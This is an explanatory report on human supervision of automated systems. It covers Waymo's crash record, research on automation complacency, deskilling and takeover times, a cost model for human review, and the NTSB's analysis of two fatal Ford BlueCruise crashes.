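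The National Academies concluded in 2025 that current machine-learning components fall short of safety-critical standards. The components rely on statistical assumptions that discount rare events, and they cannot guarantee consistent performance in all operating conditions. The committee wants developers to redesign them to keep a verified level of accuracy throughout the operational design domain. It also calls for an "outer loop", in which developers detect new kinds of object or event after deployment, collect data on them and retrain the model. This is sensible because the world keeps changing, but each retraining produces a new version of the model and so weakens the earlier test evidence.

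### Waymo's crash record

Kalra and Paddock expected some uncertainty to remain when driverless cars went into public use, and they suggested pilot deployments as an intermediate step. Waymo, which now has the best-documented record of any driverless fleet, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. That is almost the distance in the 2016 calculation, but it is spread across many software versions.

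Waymo's own researchers wrote the main peer-reviewed comparison of its cars with human drivers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025). It covered 56.7 million miles, and the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. Waymo has since extended the comparison up to June 2026. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the human benchmark of 3.77. They were in about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, compared with 58 expected from the benchmark.

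The benchmark comes from police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same cities, excluding motorways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes because an estimated 32 percent of these crashes go unreported. Without that last adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74 percent.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent comparison from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, used federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Companies had to report even trivial contacts, so the researchers read the descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Of 736 crashes involving several companies' vehicles, 159 met or possibly met that standard. Waymo cars without a human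 driver accounted for 64 of these, over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68 percent below the human rate of 4.06.

The results varied by city: 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 35 percent lower in San Francisco, and 3 percent higher in Austin, where Waymo had only two such crashes. They also apply only to Waymo. It publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but other companies do not, and IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that this makes it impossible to know how often their vehicles crash.

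Waymo's estimated safety advantage depends heavily on the human benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo sets the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Their rate is lower probably mainly because they counted roads across the whole urban area, including its quieter parts, and did not add unreported crashes. Waymo's method shows a 90 percent reduction in injury crashes in the city and theirs shows 76 percent, over different periods. Waymo has far fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark by either method, but a single percentage suggests more precision than the data allow.

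The IIHS method has a weakness because the companies write the crash descriptions. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to apply a similar test to the federal reports. The model classified 47 percent of the crashes with a named police agency as not worth reporting, nearly always because the description didn't mention the police. Teoh and colleagues found police involvement in 16 percent of the crashes they had rejected. If 16 percent of Waymo's rejected driverless crashes belonged in the count, its rate would be about 2.3 per million miles, still 44 percent below the human rate.

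Injury figures for driverless cars look better partly because some of the cars are empty. Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymo cars, so fewer people could get hurt. Jang compared the share of crashes that injured anyone and found that counting only occupied driverless cars narrowed the gap with human drivers by about 42 percent. Having fewer people at risk is a real benefit, though Teoh and colleagues note that extra traffic from robotaxis could cancel it.

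Jang's main analysis compares the mix of crash types, so it needs no mileage data. Driverless cars were rear-ended about eight times as often as they rear-ended another vehicle, while for human drivers the two are equally common. Sudden braking could produce this pattern by causing others to hit the car from behind. Teoh and colleagues' figures don't support that explanation, because Waymo's cars were rear-ended at a rate 40 percent below the human rate. However, there were only 13 such crashes, so the true difference could be close to zero.

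The IIHS data provide little evidence about deaths. No Waymo car was in a fatal crash during the study period, but at the human rate only about one fatal crash would be expected over 50 million miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of having none.

None of this contradicts the National Academies' conclusion about the components, because human driving is a lenient standard by engineering norms. At 25 mph, the US death rate that Kalra and Paddock used equals about 27 deaths per hundred million hours of driving, whereas the plant allowed one dangerous failure in the same number of hours. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Teoh and colleagues say that beating it does not make a vehicle "safe".

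Crash rates also do not show faults that have not yet caused a crash. Waymo knew of no collisions from its school-bus fault, so comparing crash rates would not have detected it, however many miles the comparison covered.

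## Can a human supervisor catch the failures in time?

Testing misses some faults, which people then have to find once a system is in use. In many deployments somebody has to watch the AI and step in when it goes wrong, such as the driver of a Level 2 car, an operator in a control room or a radiologist with a scanning tool. Research on automation suggests that this job is harder than it looks because the AI does most of the work.

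### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the problem in process plants and aircraft. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, observed that designers often see human operators as unreliable and try to remove them. Designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, which is mostly checking that the automatic system is working and taking over when it isn't.

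Operators need skill to take over from the AI, but they no longer get much practice. At the ENEOS plant, the AI now controls the level in the column, which staff used to control by hand. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes it swing around the target. Bainbridge argued that such skills fade without use, so an expert who has only watched for a long time may perform like a beginner. If the level starts to swing, the operator can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the last adjustment was wrong. Operators also need more skill than usual when they take over, because they do so when something unusual has happened.

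Knowledge fades as well. Operators learn how a process behaves by trying things and seeing the results, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Those on manual control would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator called to the controls by an alarm has had no such preparation, and must either act on very little information or first spend time checking what the plant is doing.

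Companies install automatic control because it does the job better than a person, then ask a person to check it. If the computer weighs more variables than the operator can, and does so faster, the operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Good automation also gives operators less practice, so the most successful systems may need the most spending on training. Simulators can provide some of that practice, but they can't reproduce faults that nobody has anticipated.

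Bainbridge was writing about computers that follow written rules, but her point about the impossible task also applies well to an AI that balances a distillation column better than its operators do. It applies less well to perception, because most adults can recognise a school bus and so can check a camera system's output without following its calculations. Even so, the remote assistant who had to identify a school bus for a Waymo car in Austin got it wrong.

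### How supervisors miss failures

People's attention drifts when they watch a screen on which almost nothing happens. Psychologists call this the *vigilance decrement*. Bainbridge, citing experiments by Mackworth, wrote that even highly motivated people can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour, and concluded that an automatic alarm must do the monitoring. That works for a pressure gauge, but a silent failure sets off no alarm. Making people keep a log doesn't help much either, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

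An alert supervisor can still miss a failure while looking at something else. *Automation complacency* means checking a system less because it has usually been right. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and found that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. Experts showed it as well as beginners, and simple practice did not eliminate it. Some of this behaviour is reasonable, since an operator with ten instruments to check should spend little time on the one that has never been wrong. But an inspection model's good record is weak evidence of how it will perform after the factory changes its steel supplier.

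*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow the machine despite visible evidence that it is wrong. A radiologist might notice a faint bleed, see that the tool has marked nothing and report a clear scan. The radiologist might also accept a mark on healthy tissue. According to Parasuraman and Manzey, training and instructions did not prevent automation bias, and it affected teams as well as individuals. A second reviewer who sees the AI's answer first may therefore add less protection than a hospital expects.

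*Situation awareness* means knowing what the system is doing, what is around it and what is likely to happen next. People build this awareness while they control something, and lose it when they stop. A driver who looks up from a phone sees the lorry ahead at once, but does not know whether a motorcycle has just moved into the blind spot.

Skill loss develops more slowly than inattention, and it affects even people who have noticed and understood the problem. An operator may know that the level in a column is too high but turn the valve too far. An alarm would not help that operator, though it might help a driver whose attention had drifted.

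It is less certain how far attention falls in real use. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes the research as mixed. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often with partial automation on. Studies also disagree about whether it changes drivers' mental workload.

### More automation, harder recovery

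If Bainbridge was right, the more a machine does for people, the worse they should cope when it breaks down. Researchers tested this by pooling 18 experiments that compared lower and higher degrees of automation. At a higher degree, a system might recommend an action instead of only displaying information, or it might act unless the person objects.

Kendall's tau measures the relation between automation and performance. It runs from −1, if performance always fell with more automation, to 1, if it always rose. The average tau was 0.51 while the automation worked and −0.34 when it broke down and people had to do the task by hand. Situation awareness also tended to fall as automation increased (−0.29), although two of the 11 experiments that measured it found the opposite.

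The sharpest losses seemed to come when the system went from analysing information to choosing what to do. In the six experiments where it did so, manual recovery averaged −0.90, but only two of the six measured recovery, so that number is weak evidence. By this distinction, a hospital tool that highlights a region on a scan is safer than one that recommends surgery.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) reports one of the 18 experiments. People benefited most when the computer carried out the actions, but only under normal conditions. They recovered worse from a failure if they had not been carrying out the task themselves. When the computer chose between options, people reported less workload and had better situation awareness, so leaving people out of a decision does not always make them less informed.

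Fourteen of the 18 experiments tested students, usually on simplified tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators in complex industrial settings, consider the selection of experiments reasonable but doubt that such results can predict performance in a complex system. They think complex systems differ from simple ones in kind and behave in essentially unpredictable ways. Their doubt is a good reason not to use a tau value to design a control room. There is still reason to expect harder recoveries, because Bainbridge's argument was based on process plants.

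### How far a car travels before the driver takes over

Driving research gives the best measurements of how long a handover takes. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They defined takeover time as the interval between a warning or a visible hazard and the moment the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. The studies yielded 520 average times for different conditions, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds.

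At 70 mph a car covers 31.3 metres every second, so in 2.72 seconds it travels 85 metres. If the driver then brakes hard, slowing by 7 metres per second every second, the car needs another 70 metres to stop. When drivers were holding a phone or another device, the mean was 3.61 seconds, in which time the car travels 113 metres before any braking.

Some of the delay is voluntary. Drivers took 2.25 seconds on average to take over in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in the least urgent ones. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang (2025) interprets the analysis by Zhang and colleagues as showing that drivers with more time generally take over later but also better.

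There are stronger reasons to expect real drivers to be slower than the mean. Almost all the studies used simulators, and only five used a real car. Participants took control a full second faster the second time they had to do it, and people in an experiment have good reason to expect a second time, unlike a driver whose car has worked well for six months. The averages also hide slow individuals, and times varied more in conditions with longer averages (a correlation of 0.82). In *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020), Martens and Zhang point out that collisions are outliers in these data, and that takeover time is not the same as takeover quality. A driver could, for example, grab the wheel within a second but steer into the next lane.

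For Level 2 cars, the most serious limit of these averages is that 486 of the 520 come from conditions in which the system prompted the driver to take over. A car that has missed a closure sign gives no prompt, so the 2.72 seconds begin only when the driver notices the problem. If the driver first spends five seconds looking at a phone, the car travels another 156 metres. Fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system, are a better guide to such cases than simulator averages.

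Earlier reviews cited by Zhang and colleagues suggested that a fully distracted driver needs more than 7 seconds' warning and that 10 seconds is adequate. At 70 mph, a car travels 313 metres in 10 seconds. A carmaker can provide that much warning when a motorway section ends at a known place. To warn of a perception error that early, the car would have to predict the error from 313 metres away, and if it could do that, it could probably avoid the error.

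### Do experts lose their skills?

Bainbridge's claim about fading skills has been tested unusually directly in medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen, and in 20 randomised trials they raised the share of examinations in which doctors found an adenoma by 8.1 percentage points.

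*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors performed without AI after they had begun using it. Four Polish centres introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021 and switched it on or off according to the date. The study compared 795 examinations from the three months before the tool arrived with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after. The same 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, performed all of them. The share of examinations that found an adenoma fell by 6.0 percentage points, from 28.4 to 22.4 percent (95 percent confidence interval for the drop 1.6 to 10.5 points). The drop remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

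That is a large drop for experienced doctors, but it may not reflect a loss of skill. In the months after the tool arrived, they still did nearly half of their examinations without it, so they had plenty of practice. A change in habits, which can happen faster than skill loss, could explain the result better. A doctor used to waiting for a mark on the screen may search less actively when no marks can appear. The study cannot separate the two explanations. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that it also cannot rule out a seasonal effect or some other change over time. The doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, and these are the adenomas that matter most for cancer.

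A Norwegian trial then found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a simpler measure than adenomas because it needs no laboratory analysis. The six experienced doctors found such a polyp in 28.3 percent of examinations before using the AI and 27.2 percent after giving it up. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 percent while using the AI. Their rate afterwards was 36.3 percent, but some of them did only a few examinations in that phase, and almost none of the apparent gain remained once the team adjusted for differences between the doctors.

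Chance alone would not easily explain the difference between the two results. In the Polish study, the odds of finding an adenoma after exposure were 0.69 times the odds before. For the experienced Norwegian doctors the ratio was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12, so a loss as large as the Polish one looks unlikely there, although a smaller one remains possible. The study designs could also matter, since the Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors stopped using it altogether and knew they were working without it. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a comment on a separate colonoscopy study by Okumura and colleagues, likewise calls the findings reassuring. None of this evidence covers doctors who trained with AI from the beginning, the generation Bainbridge's argument is mainly about.

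### When a human check adds errors

A supervisor who catches most of the AI's mistakes can still make the overall result worse, because people also override outputs that were right. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight can itself introduce errors and biases. Whether a check helps depends on three rates:

- *p* is the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong.
- *d* is the share of those wrong outputs that the person catches and corrects.
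- *f* is the share of correct outputs that the person wrongly overrides.

The check removes *p* × *d* errors per output and adds (1 − *p*) × *f*. If both kinds of error cost the same, it helps only when

*p* · *d* > (1 − *p*) · *f*

Suppose a factory's model judges a million welds and is wrong about one in 1,000. An inspector who is careful by most standards reviews every judgement, catches 70 percent of the errors and wrongly overrides only one in 500 correct judgements (*f* = 0.002). The inspector corrects 700 of the 1,000 errors but introduces 1,998 new ones, so the factory ends up with 2,298 wrong judgements instead of 1,000. The table shows the same inspector working with models of different quality.

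| The model is wrong | Errors with no check | Model errors the inspector misses | Correct judgements the inspector overrides | Errors with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 100 | 10,000 | 3,000 | 1,980 | 4,980 |
| 1 time in 1,000 | 1,000 | 300 | 1,998 | 2,298 |
| 1 time in 10,000 | 100 | 30 | 2,000 | 2,030 |

Once the model is wrong less often than about one time in 350, this inspector stops being useful and should be replaced with a better one or removed.

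A check can be worthwhile even when wrong overrides outnumber caught errors, if a missed error does enough extra harm. If a missed error does *k* times as much harm as a wrong override, the condition becomes *k* · *p* · *d* > (1 − *p*) · *f*. With one error in 1,000, the inspector is worth having if *k* is above about 2.9. Passing a bad weld on a pressure vessel could easily do a thousand times as much harm as scrapping a good one. Driving is similar, since a driver who takes the wheel unnecessarily usually does no harm. For a Level 2 car the weak point is *d*, because a driver who needs 85 metres to respond cannot catch an error that becomes visible 50 metres before the crash. Where wrong overrides do real harm, as when a doctor operates on a healthy patient, *f* matters as much as *d*.

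The table also keeps *d* at 70 percent as errors become rarer, but in practice *d* tends to fall. An inspector who checks 200 welds a day meets a model error about every five days if the model is wrong one time in 1,000. At one error in 100,000, the wait is about 500 working days, or two years. By then the inspector has spent two years checking without finding a model error, which is how complacency develops, and may never have learned what this model's errors look like. Anyone who approves an AI agent's actions one at a time is in the same position once the agent is nearly always right.

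Even a perfectly alert and rational inspector would catch fewer errors. Suppose 90 percent of the model's wrong judgements look odd to the inspector, but so do 2 percent of the right ones. If the model is wrong one time in ten, an odd-looking judgement is wrong with probability

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.02) ≈ 83 percent

and the inspector should override it. If the model is wrong one time in 1,000, the same calculation gives about 4 percent. Overriding would now be a mistake 24 times out of 25, so unless missed errors are very costly the inspector should trust the model, and *d* falls towards zero. Telling people to be more suspicious raises *d*, but it raises *f* as well. To improve both, the inspector needs better evidence, such as an X-ray of the weld.

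An organisation can learn whether human supervision helps only by measuring it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and Huang, 2025) proposes a statistical method for comparing a person with AI help, a person alone and the AI alone. Counting how often supervisors intervene is not enough, because interventions can be wrong, as they are in about three-quarters of the 2,698 cases where the inspector in the example steps in.

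### When people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compared people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI across 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. For example, if a doctor is right 80 percent of the time and an AI 90 percent, a typical pair might be right 86 percent of the time.

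The average combines two opposite results. Adding a person tended to lower performance when the AI was better than the people, but when the people were better, the pair tended to outperform either alone. This fits the arithmetic, because somebody who knows the task better than the AI can tell good advice from bad, so *d* is high and *f* is low. According to MIT Sloan, the authors' business school, combinations also showed more promise in creating content than in making decisions. The experiments ended in mid-2023 and AI has improved a great deal since, so people are probably better than the AI at fewer tasks now.

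These results concern average accuracy rather than safety. A supervisor who makes an AI slightly less accurate overall could still be worth having if they prevent the few errors that would kill somebody. An organisation may also not know whether its staff or its AI will do better on next year's cases.

*Human-AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* reports that mixed groups of physicians and language models diagnosed written medical cases more accurately than single physicians, groups of physicians, single models or groups of models. The study covered 2,133 cases and combined 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses from physicians with the answers of five models. Adding one model to a group of physicians substantially improved the result. The Max Planck Society explains that people and AI make systematically different errors, and that when the AI failed, a human often knew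 the right diagnosis.

The physicians in that study gave their own diagnoses, which a formula combined with the AI's, instead of supervising the AI. The AI's answer therefore could not bias them, and they had no long quiet periods to sit through. This avoids most of the ways supervisors fail, but it requires as much human work as having no AI. It also takes too long for driving, though radiologists may have enough time for it.

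Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, suggests reversing the usual roles, with people doing the work and AI checking it. The paper responds to LabSafety Bench, a test of how well AI models handle laboratory safety. The benchmark's developers concluded that current models were unsafe to deploy in laboratories because none identified more than 70 percent of hazards. Radpour replies that an AI with that score could still prevent accidents. If a researcher notices 80 percent of hazards and an AI independently notices 70 percent, together they miss only 6 percent (0.2 × 0.3). On a night shift, when a tired researcher might notice half, adding the AI would cut missed hazards from 50 to 15 percent. These percentages are illustrative, but Radpour also cites a clinical study in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22 to 12 percent.

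Having the AI monitor the researcher suits both, because an AI does not get bored after half an hour and a researcher who handles the chemicals keeps their skills and knows what is going on. The weak point is the assumption that the two make independent errors, which fails if the hazards that people overlook are also hard for the AI to detect. Radpour accepts that errors become most dangerous when people defer to the AI uncritically. He treats false alarms as a minor nuisance, but somebody who gets ten false warnings a day may stop reading them.

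Researchers can become much less watchful before the AI does net harm, provided they act on its warnings. If the AI notices 70 percent of hazards, the pair still does better than the researcher's original 80 percent as long as the researcher catches more than a third of what the AI misses (0.7 + 0.3 × ⅓ = 0.8). Suppose the researcher became less watchful by the same proportion as the Polish doctors did, and noticed only 63 percent of hazards. The pair would still catch about 89 percent. But on a day when the AI was down, the researcher would miss 37 percent.

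## What do fatal crashes show about drivers supervising automation?

In two crashes in early 2024, drivers using BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, hit stationary vehicles on a motorway at night at more than 70 mph. The two crashes killed three people. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered away. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reconstructs both crashes, partly from the cars' records of where the drivers were looking.

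BlueCruise keeps the car in its lane and adjusts its speed to the traffic. On certain mapped motorways, drivers may take their hands off the wheel at up to 80 mph, but they must keep watching the road. The car's *driver monitoring system* uses a camera on the steering column to track the driver's eyes and head. If the driver looks away for five continuous seconds, the system warns them, usually with a chime. The warnings become more urgent if the driver ignores them, and eventually the car slows to about 6 mph or stops.

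### San Antonio

At 9:48 p.m. on February 24, 2024, a Honda CR-V was stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 10. The road was straight, dry and lit, and traffic was light. A woman in a Chevrolet changed lanes quickly and got past the Honda. Between 5 and 15 seconds later, by her estimate, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit it at 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone, killing the Honda's driver.

The Honda was in the Ford driver's line of sight for 1,300 feet (about 400 metres), or 12 seconds. A driver with the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds who then braked hard could have stopped in about 170 metres. But this driver was following directions to a charging station on the car's central screen. BlueCruise warned him to look at the road 29 seconds before the crash and again 8 seconds before it. In the last five seconds he looked at the screen for a total of 4 seconds and at the road for 1, never for more than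 0.4 seconds at a time, and he told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." The NTSB estimates that he spent 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds looking away from the road.

Drivers who expect an empty road often miss hazards in such short glances. The NTSB cites a laboratory study by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe in which people briefly viewed road scenes. When only 1 percent of the scenes contained a hazard, they missed 57 percent of the hazards, even though these were sudden and obvious. A stopped car can be harder to recognise, because from a distance it looks much like a moving one. The main clue is that it grows larger in the driver's view, and noticing that takes more than a fraction of a second.

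### Philadelphia

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., a disabled Toyota Prius was blocking the left lane of Interstate 95, in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. The driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. A Hyundai Genesis swerved around the two cars, lost control and hit the barriers. Another Mach-E, following the Genesis, then struck the Elantra at 72.4 mph and pushed it into the Prius. The crash killed the Prius driver, who was standing in the road, and the Elantra driver, who was getting out of his car.

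The road curved here, so the Ford driver's line of sight to the Elantra was only about 524 feet (160 metres), or five seconds at her speed. The Genesis probably hid the Elantra for part of that time. A driver who takes over in the average time and brakes hard needs about 158 metres to stop from 71 mph, which would have left almost no margin, but only 84 metres to stop from 45 mph.

The monitoring system recorded the driver as looking at the road throughout the last five seconds before impact. However, a picture from its camera two seconds before impact shows her holding a dark object that looks like a phone near the top of the steering wheel. Her phone records show no call or text at that moment, but investigators could not examine the phone, so she may have been using another app. She had also been drinking. The NTSB estimates her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, roughly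 double the 0.08 at which Pennsylvania law presumes a driver is impaired.

### What the monitoring system missed

In San Antonio, the five-second timer restarted whenever the camera detected the driver looking at the road, even for 0.2 seconds. His longest look at the screen in the final five seconds lasted 1.6 seconds, so he got no warning, and the system classified him as attentive. In principle, a driver could repeatedly look away for 4.8 seconds and glance at the road for 0.2, spending 96 percent of the journey looking elsewhere without getting a warning.

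To test whether the Philadelphia driver could have used a phone undetected, investigators used a parked Mach-E at a Ford site in November 2024. A volunteer copied her position from the picture and looked at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. The system recorded him as looking through the windscreen, whether he held the phone upright or sideways. When he looked at the top of the wheel with no phone there, it correctly recorded that his eyes were off the road.

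The phone did not trigger an alert because it was in the line of sight to the road. The camera, mounted on the steering column, can estimate which way the eyes are pointing but cannot see an object between the top of the wheel and the windscreen. The test used only one volunteer, who was three inches taller than the driver. It shows that the driver could have read her phone without triggering an alert, but does not establish whether she did.

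Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, already has stricter rules. For its top ratings, a car must warn a driver who looks away for three seconds, or whose short glances away add up to 10 seconds within a 30-second period. Only a two-second look at the road resets that count. The San Antonio driver spent at least 14 of his last 30 seconds looking away, so a system built to this rule should have warned him about his repeated glances. That warning might not have saved anyone, because he had already had two in that half-minute and was soon looking at the screen again after the second.

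The NTSB wants NHTSA to require systems that count short glances and can distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone. The EU has required distraction warnings in all new vehicles since July 2026, but when the NTSB reported in March, the US had no performance standard for them.

### Why the cars did not brake

The Mach-E had two functions that might have slowed it. Ford designed the first, cruise control, not to slow for stationary vehicles (those the sensors have never detected moving) when the car is travelling above 65 mph. Automotive Dive reports that NHTSA puts the threshold at 62 mph. Radar can mistake an overpass or a sign for a stopped car, and braking sharply for an overpass on a motorway is dangerous. Ford accepted that the system would miss more obstacles in order to reduce false alarms.

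The other function was automatic emergency braking, which operates at any speed above 3 mph but requires high confidence from the combined camera and radar data. In Philadelphia, the system tracked the Genesis until 1.8 seconds before impact, then reported nothing ahead for more than a second. It detected a stationary vehicle only 0.4 seconds before impact, 15 metres away. Its confidence was 0 on a scale of 0 to 5, and braking requires 5. The system requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late for any driver to react. In San Antonio, the module that should have recorded these details saved no data from the crash, so it is less certain why the car did not brake.

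Ford told investigators that it would not expect current camera-and-radar systems to brake for a stationary vehicle in conditions like these. The owner's manual warns of limited detection of unlit vehicles at night, but it gives the car's top speed as the upper limit for detecting vehicles and does not say that cruise control does not respond to stopped cars above 65 mph. The driver may therefore not have known that they were the main protection against hitting a stopped car on a fast road at night.

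However, the driver was a poor backup for the sensors because both were likely to fail in the same situation. Darkness and high speed make a stopped car harder for people and sensors to detect.

Safety tests had revealed little of this weakness. The Mach-E's emergency braking had earned good ratings, but the American tests with a stopped vehicle went up to only 25 mph and the European ones to about 50 mph. From September 2029, a new US rule will require most new cars to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at up to 62 mph and to at least start braking at up to 90 mph. Earlier braking can help even when it cannot prevent the crash. The NTSB calculates that a car going 74 mph that starts braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph. According to a study it cites, the lower impact speed would cut the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76 percent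 to less than 1 percent.

### Speed limits and off switches

The NTSB also criticised Ford for letting drivers turn off emergency braking while using BlueCruise. Both drivers had left emergency braking on, so this option did not contribute to either crash. Noble reports in *Safety board recommends changes to Ford BlueCruise after fatal crashes* that BlueCruise version 1.4 and later will not work with emergency braking turned off.

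Speed control mattered more. The Mach-E has an optional cruise control that reads speed limits from road signs and a digital map, and drivers can set it to allow up to 20 mph over the limit. BlueCruise works without this feature. In the Philadelphia work zone, where signs set the limit at 45 mph, the feature would have allowed at most 65 mph. The car was traveling at 71 to 72 mph, so the NTSB infers that the driver was not using it. That inference holds only if the camera had read the signs, because the car's map still gave the limit as 55 mph, which would have permitted 75 mph. Both 65 and 75 mph are far too fast for a work zone, where BlueCruise also let the driver keep her hands off the wheel.

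### Alcohol, distraction and overreliance

The NTSB's "probable cause" is a judgement about why a crash happened, and the agency can also list contributing factors. It does not assign blame or legal liability.

| | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Why the driver did not respond | Distraction, likely from the navigation system | Impairment from alcohol, which cannabis may have worsened, and distraction, likely from a phone |
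| What the distraction stemmed from | Overreliance on BlueCruise and disengagement from driving | Overreliance on BlueCruise and misuse of it |
| Contributing factors | The inability of the car's systems to detect and respond to the Honda; the Honda's position, which may have been due to its driver's impairment | Driving about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone; Ford's inadequate integration of speed management with BlueCruise, which permitted excessive speed |

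Ford replied that the investigation had "found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and that alcohol was "a key factor in these incidents", according to Noble. The criticism is mostly about how Ford designed the system, which the first point does not address. A car with no broken parts can still fail to brake for a stopped vehicle if its makers chose a high threshold for braking.

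Ford's point about alcohol is much stronger for Philadelphia than for San Antonio. Police in San Antonio checked the Ford driver at the scene and saw no signs of intoxication, and the NTSB ruled out that driver's intoxication as a factor. The Honda's driver had about four times the alcohol level at which Texas law presumes impairment. That might explain why the Honda was stopped in the road, but not why the Ford hit it.

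It is hard to say how much BlueCruise contributed to the Philadelphia crash. Drunk drivers also hit stopped cars without automation, and about 30 percent of US traffic deaths occur in crashes involving alcohol impairment. The driver was also speeding and probably looking at a phone.

The San Antonio crash is better evidence of overreliance, because the driver was apparently sober and had driven the car for most of its nearly 12,000 miles. But he declined an interview, so the NTSB had to infer his state of mind from his behaviour. BlueCruise made it possible to look away for about half of a 30-second period at 75 mph without any immediate consequence. People look at navigation screens in ordinary cars too, but a driver steering by hand at that speed could hardly look away that much without drifting out of the lane.

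### Tesla's Autopilot

The NTSB had reached similar conclusions about Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system. Its first investigation of a fatal crash involving partial automation concerned a Tesla that collided with a lorry near Williston, Florida, in 2016. Autopilot monitored driver engagement by measuring force on the steering wheel, and it detected such force for a total of 25 seconds during 37 minutes of use on that trip. In a 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, the driver had been playing a game on his phone. The NTSB listed inattention stemming from overreliance among the probable causes in all of its earlier Level 2 investigations.

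Ford's camera is an improvement, because a hand on the wheel does not show where the driver is looking, but the later crashes involved much the same behaviour. The NTSB did not find that unfamiliarity with the system was a factor in any of these cases, so clearer instructions would probably not have been enough.

In December 2023, Tesla agreed to recall two million vehicles to add safeguards to its driver assistance (CBT News, *NTSB faults Ford BlueCruise*). The following spring, NHTSA reopened the case to determine whether important safety problems remained after the recall (CBT News, *NHTSA opens initial investigation into Ford BlueCruise*). Reopening the case does not mean the remedy failed, but such remedies are hard to assess because their success depends on what drivers do after the update.

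### How often does this happen?

The NTSB chose to investigate these crashes because something had gone badly wrong. When a driver notices a stopped car and steers around it, the event seldom leads to a report, so fatal crashes cannot show what share of the system's errors drivers catch.

Regulators have collected more cases but still have no crash rate. When NHTSA expanded its own BlueCruise investigation in January 2025, it had found 32 crashes and 2,004 reports of other incidents, but these counts included comparison vehicles as well as those under investigation. By June 2025 it knew of four frontal collisions involving Mach-Es with BlueCruise, two of them fatal, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA25001-01* (2025). The agency said limits in detecting stationary vehicles at highway speeds and at night "appear to be factors", as quoted in Hope's *NHTSA expands investigation into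 Ford's BlueCruise hands-free tech*. The investigation was still open when the NTSB published its findings.

Comparing manufacturers' crash totals would be misleading. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 Level 2 crashes to NHTSA and Ford reported 35. Tesla learns of most of its crashes automatically from the cars, while Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from a post on an online forum. Calculating a crash rate also requires knowing the miles driven with the system on. The NTSB recommended in 2017 that NHTSA make manufacturers report those miles, and in 2026 it closed the recommendation, rating NHTSA's action unacceptable.

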